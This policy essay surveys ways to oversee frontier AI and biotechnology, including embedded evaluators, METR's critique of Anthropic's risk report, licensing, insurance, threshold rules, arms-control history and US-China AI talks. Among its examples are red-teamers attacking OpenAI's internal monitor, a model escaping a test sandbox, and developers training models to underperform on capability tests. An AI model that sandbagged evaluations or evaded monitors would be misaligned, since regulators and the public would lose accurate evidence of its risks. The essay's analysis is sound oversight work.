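OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

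Access of this kind has uncovered problems. In October, METR reported a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, and it still depends on their permission for access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the September White House accord commits its signatories to using an external auditor or evaluator. But the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could comply by choosing a lenient auditor. Companies can also withhold evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when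 it redacted METR's November study of Anthropic's acceleration.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can restrict a bank's business. Even that power doesn't guarantee that a bank will fix its problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had been slow to force it to act on them.

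### What METR's May 2026 review achieved

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

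In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on the report and some unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a survey of employees, the lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45. Employees also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a higher level of danger, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

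Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Showing that a model cannot completely replace researchers is not enough to show that the risk is low, because AI could greatly speed up research even if people still chose its direction.

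METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use came only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

The review probably improved the report, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. But METR received the unpublished material only on 6 March, after the release. By the time it published its review, Anthropic had a more capable model that the review did not cover. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication but did not. Nothing obliged Anthropic to repeat the survey or delay a model. Kelsey similarly found that the company seeking to sell thalidomide had not proved its case, but she could keep the drug off the market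 until it did.

### Licensed private verifiers

In "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed combining private expertise with public authority. A government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators, which would compete to devise ways of meeting it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly against the target. Private regulators could pay AI-industry salaries and change a test without waiting for a legislature.

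The danger is that companies would hire the most lenient regulator. "Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors" (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The same changes would help with evaluators inside AI companies, whom the companies currently choose themselves.

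Lawmakers have proposed weaker versions. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would require the largest developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. According to Transformer, developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so a damning audit might have no more effect than METR's review did.

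### Liability and insurance

Courts can make companies more careful without approving anything in advance, but the threat of a lawsuit is weak when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk before a catastrophe left the company unable to pay. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close it came to disaster.

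Insurers can act earlier. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. Insurers therefore have a reason to find faults, unlike an auditor who wants to please a client. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. A fault in one model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies.

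Governments can require companies to carry insurance. American law has required nuclear operators to carry private insurance since 1957. Operators must now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability. A similar scheme for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but the public would still bear the cost of the worst disasters.

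### Ways to shorten the lag

Legislatures can save time by stating an aim and delegating the technical standards to an agency, as the US government did when it asked NIST to decide which DNA sequences suppliers must look for. The agency can then update the standards without a new law. This helps only if the standards are ready on time, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late.

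A law can also set a date for its own review. A metric that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold in two years, and one that doubles every three and a half months grows more than 100-fold. A two-year review would therefore suit DNA screening better than frontier AI.

Expiry dates put more pressure on lawmakers. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2*, Margan recommends temporary rules for technologies whose course regulators cannot predict, since lawmakers then have to look at the evidence before renewing the rules. A company has reason to produce new evidence promptly if its permission to use a model is due to expire, but when a safety rule expires, any delay in renewing it benefits those it restrained. In July 2023, for example, Congress failed to renew a programme that protected American chemical plants against terrorism, and the government lost its authority to inspect them.

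Margan also describes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in "Inside the Regulatory Sandbox" (2020) that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining it. This shows a benefit to the companies but not to public safety. A sandbox for frontier AI would also have to contain the model, which OpenAI's test environment failed to do in July.

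The most ambitious technique is to agree on a rule before anyone knows when it will apply. In the general form given by Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay if they are not ready. People who disagree about whether X is one year away or twenty can still agree on the rule. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research worked this way, but an AI model's abilities are much harder to measure than an embryo's age.

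### A threshold rule from measurement to duty

Suppose a law requires a government laboratory to test each new AI model before release. Fifty beginners use the model to plan a harmless laboratory project that resembles a dangerous one. If more than ten produce a workable plan, the developer must check the identity of customers who want advanced help with biology, and an inspector must confirm that the checks work before the model goes on sale.

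A developer can escape this rule by chance. A model that would help 25 per cent of all beginners to succeed is above the threshold, but there is still a 26 per cent chance that ten or fewer of the 50 will succeed, which would leave the developer with no duty. If the developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.74³, or about 60 per cent.

Lawmakers could instead impose the duty unless the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 20 per cent. In a test of 50 people, a model would be exempt only if no more than five succeeded. A model with a true rate of 25 per cent would be exempt less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 15 per cent, which doesn't need the safeguard, would be subject to the duty 78 per cent of the time. Testing more people would reduce both errors but take longer and cost more.

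A developer could also cheat by training the model to do badly on this kind of test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. American regulators revealed in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Secret tests, access to the training data and heavy penalties for cheating would make this harder.

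Even an honest test can underestimate the risk if it relies on beginners. They may use a model badly, as they did on the virology test, where recent models did far better alone. A model might pass because of the beginners' mistakes and then be far more useful to a trained biologist. The duty also starts at release, so it would not cover anyone who used the model inside the company before then.

Who sets the threshold also matters. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each new danger level, including the tests that would warn of it, before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model at the third level without having published the detailed warning tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in 2024. A company can't rewrite a threshold set by law,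 but an agency may have too much discretion.

A presidential order of June 2026 created a threshold for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release those models to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake, and proposes that government-funded research centres do the assessment. The process is also voluntary, so the government can only request access, even when it has assessed a model correctly.

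### The designs compared

The evaluators who can examine frontier AI most closely have no authority over it. Governments could fix much of this problem by assigning evaluators to companies, paying them from a common fund and sending their findings to an agency that can delay a model's release. These measures would not cover models that foreign companies develop or that people have already downloaded.

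| Design | Information | Authority to stop | Speed of revision | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | Good if the agency checks the maker's evidence | Strong, but may miss internal use | Often slow | Varies; weak if the maker does the checking | Everyone who sells in the country |
| UK AISI | Good, but voluntary | None | Fast | Good from companies, less from ministers | Developers that cooperate |
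| US CAISI | Good, but voluntary | None | Fast | Weak, because the White House controls it | Developers that cooperate |
| EU AI Office | Strong powers, few staff | Strong once a model is on the market, disputed before | Moderate | Fairly good, under pressure from Washington | Models on the EU market |
| Evaluators inside companies | Very good | None | Fast | Limited, because companies choose them | Companies that invite them |
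| Licensed private verifiers | Good if the law guarantees access | Depends on the law; none in the federal draft | Fast | Weak if companies choose and pay them | All developers the law covers |
| Liability and insurance | Poor before harm, unless insurers inspect | Mostly indirect, through cost | Slow in court, faster for insurers | Good | Anyone whom victims can identify and sue |

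## International oversight: treaties, agencies and scientific panels

A national regulator usually has authority only over people and companies operating in its country. A customer whom American DNA suppliers refuse can order from a less strict supplier abroad, and anyone who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover the chips in those data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

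Researchers can move as well. In 2016 news broke that the New York fertility doctor John Zhang had helped a couple have a boy with DNA from three people. American rules blocked the procedure, so Zhang's team treated the mother in Mexico, where, Zhang told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules".

An international agreement can close these routes, but each government that joins will want to know whether the others are complying. Governments have tried to control both nuclear and biological weapons by treaty, but they created inspectors only for nuclear weapons.

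### The Baruch Plan and the atomic agency

In early 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal studied how to prevent a nuclear arms race. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous plants. If a country ran such a plant on its own, that alone would prove a violation. The group rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because the same mines and plants can supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended.

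The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before controls were discussed, and it refused strict monitoring and sanctions (Trager, 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council and went on to test its own bomb in 1949.

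Governments then settled for less, and in 1957 they opened the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian technology. Trager notes that some critics think this sharing led countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

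The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator takes the amount of nuclear material at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with the amount present at the end. Inspectors check the figures against their own measurements. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. This is fairly easy at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. But if a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

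The worst failure of nuclear inspections was in Iraq. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared, but they uncovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Measurement had little to do with this failure. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that lets its inspectors visit more places and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but only in countries that accept it.

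Detecting a violation does not stop it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

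President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. But the treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb, and nuclear weapons could not be downloaded during those years, as some AI models can be now.

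### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. According to Trager, some powerful countries cared less about catching violators because they thought they had more effective weapons. Governments considered chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield, and the later treaty banning them did create inspectors.

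The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

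Inspectors can sometimes find a secret biological weapons programme. In 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had to let the inspectors in because it had lost the Gulf War.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have required them to declare important laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection is serious, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. Supporters wanted the visits to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and never expected them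 to catch everyone.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by an independent observer, notes that the group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in August 2026, although President Trump had promised the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to use AI to verify compliance with the convention. Труд's *Може ли биологичните оръжия да бъдат център на тежестта в преговорите* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman called Trump's idea brilliant and suggested writing it into international agreements.

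By the end of August the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But countries can withdraw their agreement to any part if the text as a whole fails. The Italian ambassador, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process could end up "imploding". The group's last five working days begin on 7 December 2026.

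If adopted, the draft would create one body to review scientific developments, another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology, and a further working group to discuss options for verification. It would not create inspectors. A review conference in 2027 would then have to act on the recommendations, and the next conference is not due until 2032.

Accusations between states also go unresolved. In 2022 Russia called a formal meeting to accuse the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. According to the American account in HS Today's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, experts from the United States and Ukraine refuted the claim in front of 89 delegations. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation and lost the vote. The evidence strongly favours the United States, but the convention has no inspectors whose findings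 could have settled the matter. The US government, in turn, alleges that China has failed to declare two military laboratories, according to Diken's *ABD'ye göre Çin, biyolojik silah araştırmalarında yapay zeka kullanıyor*.

CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Trager points out that scientists cannot admit to working on them, which makes it harder to recruit staff and build a career in the field. A ban can therefore discourage work on a weapon even without inspectors, especially if most armies have little interest in the weapon, but armies do want AI.

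### What an inspector could count

| | What to check | Can a country hide it? | Can anyone copy it? | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Weight and purity | Small amounts, yes; the plants that make it are harder to hide | No | Power and research |
| Advanced AI chips | Serial numbers, owners and locations | A few thousand, probably; hundreds of thousands, with difficulty | No, and very few factories can make them | Most of their use |
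| Large data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling | Hardly, because satellites can see them | No | Most of their use |
| Model weights | Nothing that proves how many copies exist | Yes, on a few disks | Yes, perfectly and cheaply | Most of their use |
| DNA orders | Suppliers' records, and their response to test orders | Yes, if the supplier keeps false records | Anyone can copy the sequence, but not the molecule without a laboratory | Nearly all of them |
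| Benchtop DNA synthesisers | Sales records and the machine's own log | Yes, because they are small | No | Nearly all of their use |
| Dangerous pathogens | Laboratories and their stocks | Yes | They reproduce | Vaccines and medical research |

Uranium is the only item in the table that an inspector can measure to learn something about a country's intentions. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas weapons usually need about 90 per cent. An AI chip, by contrast, is the same whether it is training a medical model or one that attacks computer networks.

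Chips are still the best thing to count in AI. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 chips and roughly 45 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Another government would probably notice a project that size. But a developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips, and most of 2026's Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

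Inspectors who know where chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a record of the model it is working on. Developers would keep enough information about their training for inspectors to check the records against it. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips took part in undeclared training and left a record of it, inspectors would need to sample only 59 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if the country has an undeclared data centre, just as nuclear bookkeeping failed in Iraq because the country used undeclared sites.

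A treaty could limit who trains the next frontier model, but that limit would not cover models that already exist. Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, no inspector can establish that every copy is gone.

DNA synthesis is easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors do not need to understand a country's whole biotechnology industry. They can place harmless test orders to check whether suppliers refuse suspicious requests, as NIST will do under the American rules. But a country that wanted biological weapons could make its own DNA or start from a natural pathogen. Synthesis screening is therefore useful for checking private customers and could not verify that countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention.

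### Scientific panels and proposed agencies

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's members published their first findings on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. They warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities and that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it.

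The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that more than 40 frameworks and sets of guidelines for AI already exist, but that they are inconsistent and largely untested. Another framework would not help much unless somebody checked whether it worked.

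The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no regulatory power. Its members include only findings with broad scientific support, which makes its reports more credible but slower to produce. The panel's *Preliminary Report* announces shorter briefs on urgent topics and a second annual report in time for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The panel also overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio led the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The report covers the risks of the most capable models in more depth, while the panel also covers subjects such as jobs, culture and human rights, and answers to every UN member. Neither can make a company hand over evidence. The United States, where most of that evidence is, declined to endorse the 2026 report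 and voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members.

Scientific advice has had most influence where governments had already agreed to act on it, and the UN panel on AI has no treaty of this kind to inform. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, required countries to halve their use of certain ozone-destroying chemicals and let members tighten the limits as scientists learned more. Within three years, members had agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

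In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. The offer appeals to governments that can't build or inspect frontier models themselves. But it was mainly a plan for sharing technology and setting standards, and China did not offer to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

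Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect and audit the most capable projects. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide what it may inspect on their territory. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect every country except the United States and China, the two that most need inspecting. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

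Others propose a joint laboratory. One version resembles CERN, the European particle physics centre, where countries share equipment that most could not afford alone. That would spread expertise but not slow any rival project. In "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)" (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose that a single international laboratory develop the most advanced AI and that governments forbid all other attempts. This repeats the Acheson-Lilienthal idea and shares its advantage, since any large project outside the laboratory would itself be a violation. It also shares the Baruch Plan's difficulty, since the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure the controls worked.

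### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have 90 per cent of that computing power between them, so they could achieve a lot without other countries. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and biosecurity unofficially for some time, and Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, saw signs of official cooperation after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. The two presidents met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have now made a few written commitments and a larger number of remarks. The American side calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

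| Date | What was announced | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange by November | White House fact sheet |
| 25 September | A channel for communicating about SI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| 10 November | An exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release | Expectation in a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
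| 19 November | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control | China's official news agency, describing what Xi told Trump |
| 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent in a television interview |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump to reporters |

The September commitments are the firmest. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which says the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the fact sheet does not say when the channel will start, which incidents count or what each side must disclose. The fact sheet is American, and China did not immediately comment on it, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication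 channel' for AI incidents*.

Bessent's speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), shows what the dialogue between the two countries could become. If each government knew how the other tested its models, they might at least agree on which results count as dangerous.

The November announcement about military decisions got more attention but commits the two countries to less. It rests on what Bessent told CNBC, as reported by The Straits Times. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI in general. Bessent also used two different standards in one sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision but that AI should not act alone in "major" ones. A drone that picks its own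 target would break the first standard but perhaps not the second. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because whether a weapon requires human approval may depend on a software setting.

According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". These two remarks are compatible only if the regulations do not disadvantage whoever is ahead.

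### Starting with DNA screening

ChinaTalk recommends that the two countries begin with synthesis screening, which comes close to meeting that condition. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation, where a country loses out if it keeps its promise and the other cheats, from demonstrated cooperation, where each country does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other the evidence. A limit on training frontier models is contingent, but screening can be demonstrated, because an American rule against selling dangerous DNA to strangers protects Americans even if China has no such rule.

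China has its own reasons to act. It does not want another pandemic to start there, and many of its AI developers publish their models' weights, so it cannot rely on safeguards inside the models. Two large Chinese-linked suppliers, BGI and GenScript, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese authorities are used to checking people's identities, which is the hardest part of screening DNA orders. The burden on industry would be small, since ordering DNA takes only days of the years needed to develop a drug.

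The United States can now cite NSTM-6 as evidence of its commitment, though the policy's gap for private buyers weakens that evidence. The two governments could also exchange the results of test orders, which would reveal little about either country's research. Screening does not appear in any of the announcements from September or November.

A successful agreement on screening between the two countries would close one of the easier routes to misuse and give officials some practice at working together. It would be weak evidence that the same officials could agree to limit frontier AI, since the countries would have agreed on screening because neither had to trust the other.

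### Whether rivals would accept inspectors

Sceptics think that agreements on anything more important will fail. Trager, who favours international controls, concedes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. On 21 November 2026, the day after Bessent described the agreement on military AI, UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended with a decision to continue them for two more years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), most countries supported work towards a treaty, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

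The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own country win a war. If no level of access allows detection without giving away that advantage, the two sides will keep competing even though both would prefer a limit. The problem looks severe for AI, because an inspector who examines a training run closely enough to know what the model can do may also learn how to build it. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without learning how to build it.

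The Soviet Union eventually accepted inspectors from its main enemy, the United States. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles and to check each other by satellite, without inspections on the ground. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Inspectors confirmed that one permitted type of missile was not a banned one by measuring the radiation from its closed canister, so they did not have to see the design.

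These agreements did not require friendship or trust, and they were not permanent. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Still, the Soviet position changed over the four decades from 1946 to 1987, so a refusal today does not prove that a government will always refuse.

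Two conditions that helped produce the 1987 missile treaty are missing in AI. Each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even without the missiles it gave up, whereas the leader in AI may believe it would lose everything by accepting a limit. The negotiators also had a method of inspection that protected secrets. For AI, inspectors could count chips and meter a data centre's electricity without seeing any model, but they would learn only how much training a country could do, not what it was training. They could learn more from the saved records Shavit proposed, but that design still needed research when it was described, and no government has yet let a rival try it in a working data centre.

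## The power of the overseers themselves

An international nuclear inspector can report a violation but can't shut down a reactor. An agency that had to stop a dangerous AI model or experiment would need more power than that and would have to use it quickly. The people it restrained would want to control that power. A company could use it to delay a rival's release, and a president could use it to switch off software that critics relied on. Making the agency too weak to be worth capturing would probably also leave it unable to stop anyone.

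### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the best-known argument for very strong oversight. It runs:

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put one back. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
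2. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but only through luck. An atomic bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. It could have turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop individuals from preparing a crime, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
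4. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Devastation means at least the equivalent of 15 per cent of humanity dying, or of world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

The fourth statement is the hypothesis itself, and the first three don't imply it. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

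Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight, and with some technologies one would be enough. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, so the idea has become more practical.

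One country without such policing could endanger all the others, and governments may have their own reasons to strike first or cut corners. Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection would also require strong global governance. For the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower that could impose its will on everyone else would be enough. Governments might have only hours or days of warning, so they would have to build the system in advance, even if they left it switched off. Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh it.

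The urn analogy doesn't include an estimate of how likely a black ball is. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that statistics can't settle the question until somebody draws a black ball or empties the urn. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention is less random than the analogy suggests. Engineers build each technology from earlier ones, so they could map in advance where the dangerous ones probably lie.

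The forum essay adds that many dangers have antidotes (cheap vaccines would be one for engineered disease) and that faster and broader research finds them sooner, but an antidote has to arrive in time. If a danger and its only antidote arrive in random order, the antidote comes first half the time. With three such dangers, all three antidotes come first only one time in eight. If each danger has two antidotes and either is enough, the chance of having one in time for all three dangers rises to about 30 per cent. The odds also improve if people can survive a danger for some years while they look for the antidote.

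Surveillance on this scale could itself be a catastrophe. According to the essay, states have come closer to Bostrom's threshold than lone attackers have. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's rule by invading in 1979, but a world government would have no neighbour to do the same. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as humanity's. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule also makes some of its victims want civilisation destroyed, though his main example comes from a novel.

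These objections are much stronger against universal surveillance than against Bostrom's narrower proposals, such as background checks in some laboratories. But one of the narrower proposals would also affect who holds power. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs a synthesiser. That would make misuse harder, but it would also give those companies the whole market.

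### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that a society cannot settle once and for all how much power its government should have. They begin with the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who made his city rich and secure but whom nobody could control. In the epic, the gods create an equal, Enkidu, to restrain him, but the two become friends. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the story as a warning about relying on one powerful person to check another.

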